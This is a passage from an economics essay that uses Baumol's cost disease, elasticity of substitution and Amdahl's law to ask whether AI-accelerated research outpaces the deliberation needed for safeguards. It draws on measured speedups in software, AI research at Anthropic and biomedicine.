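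Cheaper legal work could also increase demand for it. Abramowicz simulated lawsuits in which each side has an imperfect idea of how strong the case is. With his baseline settings, halving the cost of litigation made 2.3 times as many cases go forward, so total spending on litigation rose by about 15 per cent. Other settings left the number of cases unchanged or more than tripled it. He has no data to choose between them, so the simulation shows only that lower costs can lead to more legal work overall.

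Courts would then have too few judges for the extra cases. AI could help judges with drafting, but they may still want to understand every order they sign and make sure they agree with it. Abramowicz compares the possible result to India, which has few judges for its population. Judges there sometimes hear more than thirty cases in a day, and people still wait a long time for a trial. The same could happen to a regulator if AI made it cheap for companies and campaigners to file thousands of detailed objections.

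### What money can and cannot buy

In the interview *Symphony Orchestra Economics*, Baumol said he was happy to have his name attached to the cost disease because it "can be made benign once its nature is widely understood". He later argued that a society whose productivity is rising can afford its slow services, even as they take a larger share of its income. The numerical example supports this argument. Deliberation's share of labour rises from 5 to 34 per cent, but people have 6.9 times as much of both research and deliberation as before.

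The harder problem is getting someone to pay for deliberation, which depends heavily on taxes. Silicon Continent's *Can AI solve Europe's problems?* argues that AI may worsen public finances through Baumol's cost disease. As productivity raises wages elsewhere, governments have to pay teachers, police and civil servants more for much the same output, so they must raise taxes, cut services or run deficits. In 1967, Baumol described reform-minded mayors who took office expecting to find waste and corruption, and were baffled when removing them did not balance the budget. A parliament that asked for seven times as many staff could meet the same suspicion of waste. Baumol also pointed out that a city cannot keep raising taxes on its own, because residents and businesses can move away.

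Even when a service is affordable on average, some people may be unable to pay for it. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, an article in *Intereconomics*, considers what to do when rising prices put some services out of reach of poorer people. In deliberation, the equivalent would be a small country that cannot send enough experts to a treaty conference, or a patients' group that cannot pay a lawyer to answer a company's submissions. Spending on deliberation as a whole would help them only if some of the money reached them.

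If governments do find the money, extra staff could increase the number of safeguards finished each year, as the parallel committees described earlier could. But agreement on any one safeguard might not come much faster, just as hiring four more musicians does not halve the time it takes to perform Schubert's quartet.

Consent is particularly hard to speed up with money because somebody else has to give it. Silicon Continent reports that German companies have had AI projects frozen for months while they negotiated with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. A company may be able to shorten the wait by promising to retrain staff or compensate those who lose their jobs. Governments can make similar offers, such as paying farmers to accept a costly rule on livestock diseases. Such offers work best when the objection is about money. A country that refuses weapons inspections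 because it fears spying may not change its mind for a larger payment, and its rivals may need to see years of good behaviour before they trust its promises.

Some delays are deliberate. European aviation rules require human pilots on the flight deck even though autopilots can handle most of a flight, and Silicon Continent describes such requirements for human oversight as intentional bottlenecks. A waiting period that gives the public time to object to a new rule is another example. A richer government could hire more people to read the objections, but shortening the period would still leave people less time to object.

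## How far fast work can substitute for slow work

Baumol worked out what happens if people insist on as much deliberation for each research result as before, and what happens if they cut back just enough to keep their spending shares unchanged. Economists describe both responses with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. If deliberation becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to research, and people respond by using 0.5 per cent less of it relative to research, the elasticity is 0.5. It is zero if people insist on a fixed ratio and one if they keep spending shares constant.

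An elasticity of 0.5 gives a result in between. In the example where 5 of every 100 workers deliberate and research becomes ten times more productive, deliberation's share of labour would rise to 14 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under a fixed ratio. Each research result would get about a third as much deliberation as before.

### One formula for both models

The constant-elasticity production function turns this number into a prediction of total output. It assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far the inputs change. Suppose research makes up a share p of the original work and becomes s times faster, while the amount of deliberation stays as it was. Compared with its old level,

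output = (p × s^r + (1 − p))^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

The formula raises the research multiple s to the power r, averages the result with deliberation's multiple, which is still 1, and then raises that average to the power 1/r. When the elasticity is below one, r is negative, so s^r shrinks towards zero as research gets faster. Only deliberation's term then remains, and output approaches a ceiling. As the elasticity approaches one, the formula approaches s^p, which has no ceiling.

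With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. Raising a number to the power −1 means dividing one by it, so the formula becomes

output = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's formula. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that Amdahl's law is a weighted harmonic mean, a kind of average in which the smallest values count most. If two equally weighted inputs both start at 1 and one of them grows without limit, their harmonic mean never exceeds 2. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example that fits this case, an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Writing the think-pieces a hundred times faster might only double the size of that economy.

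The table uses the earlier example, in which deliberation is 40 per cent of the original work. Amdahl's law measures that share in time, while economists usually measure it in spending.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with research 10 times faster | Output with unlimited research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 39 |
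| 1 | 4.0 | No ceiling |

For a tenfold speedup, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a moderately different result from one of 0.8. For an unlimited speedup, the overall gain is 2.5-fold at 0.5 and 39-fold at 0.8. Predicting the effects of extremely fast research therefore requires a precise elasticity, but the available estimates are rough. Benjamin Jones cites a 2019 study he co-wrote, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value of about 0.5 in the median field. That study measured how well members of a research team substitute for one another, not how well research substitutes for lawmaking.

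### Whether people can move between the two

Baumol's fixed-ratio case also led to Amdahl's formula, but only because workers could move from research to deliberation. Suppose that 60 people do research and 40 deliberate, and that research becomes ten times faster, so six people can do the work of 60. If the other 54 can deliberate as well as anyone else, output rises 2.17-fold. If they cannot deliberate at all, output does not rise, because the 40 deliberators get through only as much as before, and the 54 have nothing useful to do.

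In Amdahl's example, the resource that moves from fast work to slow work is time. A computer that finishes the fast part of a job immediately starts on the slow part.

In Benjamin Jones's model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make the fastest progress. If the two must be used in fixed proportions, his formula becomes Amdahl's. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a third of the budget initially going to machines, infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times if the laboratory couldn't shift its budget. In the example with 40 per cent deliberation, shifting the budget raises the maximum speedup from 2.5 to 6.25. As research becomes almost free, the whole budget can go to deliberation, which then receives two and a half times as much as before.

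Legislative work falls between the case where people can move freely between jobs and the case where nobody can. A chemist whose job has gone to an AI system can join a committee's staff or give evidence to it, and a government can use its savings on research to hire lawyers and interpreters, so staff work is close to the first case. Voting is close to the second, because the chemist would have to win a seat and the number of seats is fixed.

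Whether researchers change jobs matters less for a single safeguard, which arrives sooner either way because faster research lets the legislature start on it earlier. But a legislature that was already fully occupied still finishes no more safeguards a year than before, and a safeguard that has to wait may lose some of the time saved.

### Weak links in the American economy

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output however much the other tasks improve. The economist Michael Kremer based his 1993 O-ring theory of economic development on this idea. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, adds that organisational and political change can also be a weak link.

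*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the most detailed attempt to measure the effect, treats the economy as a large number of essential tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. More spot-welding, for example, cannot make up for missing windscreens. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper, as when a carmaker replaces a welder with a robot.

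In this model, a firm automates a task when a machine and a worker can do it at the same cost, so productivity does not jump at the switch. It rises afterwards because machines keep improving faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

They then asked what would have happened if automation had stopped spreading in 1950. In this counterfactual, machines keep improving at their historical rate, but firms can use them only for the tasks that machines already performed in 1950, about a third of the total. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 disappears. As the automated tasks become cheap, nearly all spending goes to the other tasks, so further improvements in the machines add little to productivity. The share of income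 earned by machines and other capital falls almost to zero instead of reaching 42 per cent.

The 87 per cent figure is uncertain, and drops to 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1. A bigger weakness is that Jones and Tonetti obtained their record of which tasks were automated, and when, by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how far each had been automated by a given date. If automation spread at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and they give no figure for the lost growth in private business in that case. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a February presentation of the paper, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half. The finding that growth depended on bringing machines to new tasks is more believable than any particular percentage.

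Jones and Tonetti's case for a low elasticity is stronger. Studies of how well capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also point to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough more of it to raise that share.

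An AI that only makes research faster resembles the economy frozen in 1950. Each further increase in speed is worth less than the last, and most of the remaining gain comes from extending AI to tasks it does not yet perform, including those involved in deliberation.

### Why the explosion waits for the last weak links

Jones and Tonetti also used their model to simulate future growth. The model contains a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In one simulation, machines improve at the same pace as in private business as a whole. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been on the old trend. In the other, every industry automates as fast as computer manufacturing has. Growth starts at 4.2 per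 cent and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, but does not become explosive, with income heading to infinity, until around 2060. Charles Jones (2026) presented a later version of this fast simulation to Stanford alumni in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In that version, growth is 13 per cent by about 2040.

The delay follows from the formula. Suppose machines perform some share of the economy's tasks infinitely well, while people do the rest as before. With an elasticity of 0.3, automating half of the tasks raises output to only 1.35 times its old level. Output reaches 3.6 times that level at 95 per cent automation, 7.2 times at 99 per cent and 19 times at 99.9 per cent. The limit on output disappears only when no human task is left. Most of the possible gain therefore comes at the end, even if automation proceeds steadily.

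These figures are sensitive too. According to Conversable Economist, Charles Jones calculates in his published article that replacing half of the economy's inputs would raise output by 19 per cent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will eventually do every task. If 3 per cent of tasks stay with people permanently, growth speeds up for a while and then falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at their work. They describe this as the economy succumbing to Baumol's cost disease. In the slower simulation, nobody could distinguish this future from full automation for about 75 years. Rapid progress in research is therefore poor evidence about whether deliberation will remain a bottleneck.

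Their examples of tasks likely to stay with people for at least several decades include running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Negotiating a treaty seems to belong on the same list. However, the simulations are about income, and Charles Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms.

### What the critics dispute

Some critics accept the model but reject its inputs. The blog Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. Its author argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early, between 2017 and 2023, to reflect general-purpose AI. This is a reasonable objection to a growth forecast, because a robot that can rewire a house removes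 the need for an electrician. The objection is weaker for deliberation, because a parliament needs its members' votes even when a machine could reach a better decision.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas in practice strong incentives would direct research towards the bottlenecks. He also suggests counting AI systems as a growing workforce of digital labour and allowing for tasks that people and machines do together, but concedes that these extensions are much easier to propose than to build. The point about incentives is persuasive for industry, where a firm profits from automating its most expensive step. It is less persuasive for a treaty that twenty governments must ratify, because it is hard to name anyone who would earn money by speeding up ratification.

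A deeper disagreement is whether the elasticity is constant at all. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, considers AI research in which thinking becomes abundant while computing power stays fixed. It reports that economic estimates imply a ceiling of 2 to 100 times the current pace. Those estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to a change of several orders of magnitude is guesswork. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to redesign their work around a sudden abundance of one input. The measured elasticity for AI research is also in dispute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the function to data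 from four AI companies and got sharply different results.

An Alignment Forum commenter on *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research had already changed by orders of magnitude, and that if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck by now, which has not happened. The essay's author accepted the argument. It is harder to apply to lawmaking, because nobody has yet seen research outgrow deliberation by a factor of a thousand. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* also argues that a high elasticity measured in today's economy cannot rule out a bottleneck later.

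Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed but let people invent new procedures for each one, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough and then a satellite-guided tractor. Their model leaves out changes that make a task unnecessary.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model how firms redesign work around AI. In their model, each firm produces through a sequence of steps in fixed proportions. When an AI system performs several neighbouring steps in a row, a person has to check only the last result. A data scientist might let an AI fetch the data, analyse them and draft the report, and then review only the report. In the short run, a firm can use AI only within existing jobs, but over time it can redesign the jobs. Although every firm in the model works in fixed proportions, differences between firms can make the economy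 behave as though it had a constant elasticity of substitution above zero. An estimate for a whole economy may therefore overstate how flexible any single institution is.

The gains are greatest when the steps that suit AI lie next to each other. In preparing a lecture, these steps follow one another, but in tutoring they alternate with rapid exchanges with the student. Demirer and colleagues found that AI does fewer of these steps in occupations where they are scattered, even when the total share of suitable steps is the same. An AI model supplied the order of steps for each occupation, so the result is tentative. If it holds, a ministry could delegate most of the background work on a bill to AI in one uninterrupted sequence, while negotiators who have to consult their capitals after every offer would gain much less.

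Partial automation can also disappoint because doing one task helps workers stay good at related ones. *Workflows and Automation* shows in a model that automating the first few tasks of a closely related group may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing them by hand for practice. An aide who lets AI read all the evidence may question witnesses less well, so might sensibly keep reading some of it. Automating the rest of the group then adds more to output than automating the first few tasks did.

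Finally, some slow work was useful but not necessary. A committee may have held thirty hearings because it had time to fill while the scientists did their six years of research. In Amdahl's formula, all thirty hearings count as part of the job. If one of the four years of deliberation in the running example was unnecessary in this way and the committee dropped it, the speedup from tenfold faster research would rise from 2.17 to 2.8. Deciding which hearings to drop is difficult, because their value may become clear only when a law fails.

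### What could stand in for deliberation

Better evidence can replace some argument. Legislators who disagree about whether a pathogen spreads through the air may spend months hearing rival experts, when a decisive experiment could settle the question in a week. For this part of the work, the elasticity of substitution between research and deliberation may be fairly high. Evidence helps less when the dispute is over who should pay, or how much risk to accept in return for a useful technology.

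Technical defences can replace more of the slow work. Forethought points out that the constant-elasticity function assumes every input is needed, whereas a goal with several possible routes depends on the best one. Suppose a government can control a hazard with a law, which takes six years of research and four of deliberation, or with an air filter, which takes ten years of research and six months of approval. The law takes 10 years in total and the filter 10.5, so the government chooses the law. If research becomes ten times faster, the law takes 4.6 years and the filter only 1.5. Switching to the filter gives a speedup of 6.7, far above the ceiling of 2.5 that Amdahl's formula correctly sets for the law. The government can exceed that ceiling because its aim is protection, which either route provides.

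Fast work can substitute for slow work only if a defence exists that needs little agreement. A filter is one such defence, but it does nothing about a rival country's growing nuclear arsenal.

Research cannot substitute for consent. If nine countries accept weapons inspections and a tenth refuses, no amount of research by the nine entitles inspectors to enter the tenth's laboratories. Better evidence might persuade its government, and cheaper or less intrusive inspections might make agreement easier, but the government still has to agree. The elasticity of substitution between research and consent is therefore effectively zero in a treaty that every country must sign.

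The same is true of choosing what a safeguard is for. Charles Jones (2026) writes in the working paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix at enormous speed, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. The Gradient argues that deciding what to produce is a social process, and that people may have to take part in it to find out what kind of society they want. An AI system could predict, perhaps very accurately, how citizens would vote on banning a line of research, but they would still have reason to object if a government treated the prediction as their decision.

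## How much AI has sped up research so far

The tenfold speedup in the running example is an assumption. Premise 1, that AI greatly speeds up research, is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it varies by field. Software has the most evidence, because programmers adopted AI early and their projects have a dated record of every change. But much of this evidence measures how much people produce, and a developer who writes twice as much code doesn't necessarily finish a program in half the time.

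### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools from 2022 to 2026, based on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and asynchronous agents take a whole task and work on it alone.

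Developers often adopt a tool when they are about to be busy, so comparing their work before and after adoption would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks. They went back a year because many developers who appear to work without AI today use it privately. They compared how the two groups' output changed after that week. Both groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and the researchers repeated the analysis on coding tools without AI as a check.

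| What developers produced | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions issued to users) | 1.3 |

Most of the gain in coding is lost before release. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still have to review changes and prepare each version. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next. At that value, the constant-elasticity formula implies that output would rise by only 26 per cent even if AI sped up half of the original work without limit.

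Users have gained even less. Since mid-2025, new apps have appeared faster in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the rate has barely risen on SourceForge. People did not use new apps more in the first three months after launch on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

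A count of releases is a rough measure, because a version with ten new features counts the same as a version with one, so developers may be achieving more than the figure of 1.3 suggests. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, since generative AI has advanced furthest in software.

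### Timing developers and asking them

A more direct method is to time people doing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in two trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

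METR's second trial began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, a speedup of 1.04. Both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers them unreliable and probably too low, because the trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI.

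METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but might sensibly not have built it at all without AI. For the same reason, Epoch AI says its estimates of how long engineers who use OpenAI's Codex would have needed to reproduce their output by hand are an upper bound on the time they saved.

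Even the lower figures could be too high. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the finished work of two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. In the first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20 per cent when it had slowed them down by about as much.

### What happened inside Anthropic

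AI companies use AI more heavily than almost anyone else, and the most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs. These shares do not measure how much faster research goes. If AI wrote nine tenths of the code but engineers spent all the time they saved on checking it, the work would go no faster.

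Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the effect on research output, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the work is one, the researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

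The estimated increase in total output hardly changes with other elasticities of substitution between code and thinking. Output grows by a factor of 2.75 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 2.91 at an elasticity of 2. When code is a poor substitute for thinking, researchers have little use for extra code, so they would produce eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster, which would free so much time for thinking that total output would still nearly triple. These assumptions rule out strictly fixed proportions, because even if coding took no time, researchers could only double the rest of their work and would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

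Kwa concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, twice the figure that Demirer and colleagues found. The two estimates differ in the stages and people they cover, and in how extra code is counted. Kwa's main calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, a rough figure from METR's first trial, Kwa's estimate of the speedup falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write programs they barely need because doing so has become easy and enjoyable. Allowing for some of this, Kwa puts the speedup of researchers at about 2.5, while noting that others at METR disagree.

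Speeding up researchers speeds up AI research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computer chips. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gives a rule of thumb for this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The overall research speedup is roughly the researchers' speedup to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. With no extra chips, Kwa's 2.83-fold speedup for researchers becomes a 1.77-fold speedup for research.

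Greenblatt was responding to an Anthropic staff survey from March 2026, in which the median employee reported a fourfold gain in productivity. He thought it very unlikely that researchers were actually working four times as fast, and guessed 1.55 times instead. He also attributed about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which don't get larger just because researchers work faster. By his estimates, researchers working 1.55 times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.18 times as fast. He stressed that the exponents in his calculation are uncertain and that other plausible values would change the result substantially.

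### METR's measurement from the results

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead measures how quickly the models improved. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests of AI capability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

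Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast.

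Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less clearly defined work could be slower.

Anthropic's estimate is close to METR's. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

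Greenblatt's low figure dates from the spring and METR's from the autumn, so some of the difference between them may be real acceleration, but the methods are too different to show how much. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives better evidence of a trend because it applies one standard throughout. It puts the speedup of research engineering at 1.4x at the start of 2026 and about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later.

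### Mathematics

Mathematics has no laboratory work, so checking and reading are almost the only things that can slow down AI-assisted research. Checking can still take up much of the effort that AI saves, as it did for the AdaBoost researchers.

Progress in mathematics is also hard to express as a speedup, because an open problem has no earlier solution time to compare against. If a model solved a problem in one day after it had been open for thirty years, the ratio would be about 11,000, but the thirty years would include time when nobody was working on it.

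### Biomedicine and the steps that take years

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publication. Only one, carrying out the experiments, is mainly physical. From a review of published results, they concluded that the AI of the time could make research about twice as fast. Future systems might speed up cognitive tasks by up to 100 times and physical tasks by up to 25 times.

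The largest speedups in the review were for work done on a computer. One system wrote encyclopaedia-style articles in eight minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours human editors reported, a speedup of 75 to 300 times. Gains in laboratories were usually smaller. A robotic chemistry system made a set of twenty compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, a speedup of 1.7 times. A protein engineering project that would normally take six to twelve months still took six months, partly because of shipping delays. Its researchers thought continuous operation could cut that to one or two weeks. A few automated laboratories did much better, including one that isolated microbes more than twenty times as fast as people could by hand.

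Many of these figures come from developers describing their own systems, and each covers one task under favourable conditions. Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. The interviewees found it plausible that writing, reviewing and publishing papers could become much faster. All eight expected scientists' slow adoption of new tools to be a critical bottleneck.

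Amdahl's law shows why the highest figures would not apply to a whole project. Suppose a study spends 40 per cent of its time on thinking, 40 per cent on laboratory work and 20 per cent waiting for cells to grow or animals to age. If thinking became 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, but the waiting did not change, the whole study would be only 4.5 times faster. If the study had involved no waiting to begin with, the same improvements would make it 40 times faster.

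Drug development has the longest waits. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to find a candidate drug for lung scarring in 18 months instead of at least five or six years, which is 3.3 to 4 times as fast. This speedup covers only the work up to choosing a candidate, before any trials in people.

If a typical drug needed five and a half years of research and then eight years of trials and approval, cutting the research to 18 months would reduce the total from 13.5 years to 9.5. Making the research 3.7 times faster would make the whole process only 1.4 times faster. The eight years is an assumption, but a similar period would give a similar result.

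### Whether bottlenecks cap AI research itself

If AI research had no comparable delay, its speedup could grow far beyond the current factor of about two. In 2025 the forecast AI 2027 described AI systems that make AI research 25 times faster, then 250 times and eventually about 2,000 times. Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected that this was a bet against Amdahl's law. Besides running experiments, building a better model involves collecting data, designing tests and many other activities. He argued that if AI could not help with some of these, they would soon limit the overall speedup.

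Under Amdahl's Law, a speedup of 25 requires the unaccelerated share of the original working time to be below 4 per cent. A speedup of 2,000 requires it to be below 0.05 per cent, which is less than one hour a year for someone who works 2,000 hours.

Greenblatt replied that the forecast's definitions already accounted for this. Its "superhuman AI researcher" must be able to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including any part that would otherwise hold up the work. It would also run perhaps thirty times faster than a person, so it would finish a task that much faster even if it were only slightly better than people at it and extra copies didn't help. Any limit on the speedup would have to come from something other than thinking, mainly the supply of computing power.

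Newman accepted this and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he thought such a general system might take longer to build than he had first assumed, since people would have to reach the milestone before they could benefit from it. He also still doubted the highest speedups, at which even a minor obstacle would matter. Greenblatt thought the forecast's speedups were too high. The main uncertainty left by their exchange is when AI will be able to do every part of the job. The steep drop from lines of code to releases suggests that current systems are still some way from that point.

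The discussion also left open how much research a fixed supply of chips can support. One participant suspected that much better judgement and flawless execution could make the same computing power over a hundred times as useful. They guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same chips as the median one. Two more tenfold gains would take an AI system to a hundred times the best employee's level. This estimate starts from a guess about people and extrapolates far beyond human ability.

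*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models part of this dispute, namely whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, progress depends on capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and on efficiency, which is how much research AI produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks AI cannot do, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

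Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks and assumes that people can move to the tasks AI cannot do. If AI could perform half of the tasks with unlimited efficiency, research would become about six times faster. If it could perform nine tenths of them, research would become more than 350 times faster. The maximum speedup can therefore rise very quickly as AI becomes able to do more tasks, but research approaches that maximum only if AI becomes efficient enough to supply the labour.

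Research progress can sustain its own acceleration, even as new ideas get harder to find, if each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles both efficiency and the ceiling set by capability. Tadepalli estimates that with each such doubling, the ceiling doubles 3.45 times and efficiency 1.07 times, which puts efficiency only just above the threshold of one. The uncertainty around both estimates includes values below one.

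When Tadepalli ran simulations with values drawn from the plausible range for each input, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 per cent of them. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent. No acceleration occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49 per cent figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which was central to Greenblatt's reply. Including it would probably make an acceleration less likely, while a growing supply of chips would make it more likely.

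### The range by field

The table brings together the best available figures. They measure different things, so small differences between them mean little.

| Field | Speedup so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.3 | Releases per developer, from Demirer and colleagues |
| AI research | 1.1 to 2.9, probably just under 2 | Pace of model improvement at Anthropic, from METR |
| Biomedical research before trials | About 2, and up to 4 for one drug | Literature review by Hebenstreit and colleagues |
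| Some single tasks done entirely on a computer | Up to about 300 | Published results reviewed by Hebenstreit and colleagues |

Premise 1 therefore holds today, but with a smaller speedup than the examples assumed. If AI made research 1.3 times as fast, the safeguard that needs six years of research and four of deliberation would take 8.6 years instead of ten. If it made research twice as fast, the safeguard would take 7 years. Deliberation would account for 46 per cent of the time in the first case and 57 per cent in the second, up from 40 per cent without AI. So far only single tasks, most of them done entirely on computers, have reached the tenfold speedup assumed earlier.

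## Whether faster research means faster hazards

Amdahl's law also applies to premise 2, that faster research brings hazards faster. A scientific paper harms nobody until someone turns it into something that works, which may take experiments, equipment, money and skilled people. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others, so the slow steps limit how quickly hazards arrive, as they do for safeguards.

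Faster research does not automatically favour hazards. Suppose a new weapon needs three years of research, followed by five years of testing, building a factory and training people to use it. Making the research ten times faster cuts the total from eight years to 5.3, a speedup of 1.5, and even instant research would only raise that to 1.6. The ten-year safeguard in the running example speeds up more, to 4.6 years. If work on both started on the same day, the safeguard would arrive two years after the weapon at the old pace, but about eight months before it at the new one. However, governments rarely start on a safeguard that early, often because they don't know that anyone is developing the weapon.

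Lower latency also does not necessarily mean higher throughput, for either weapons or safeguards. Several weapons may arrive close together just after research speeds up, but hazards will keep arriving more often only if people start more projects, which they might well do if research became cheaper.

### How slowly new technology spreads

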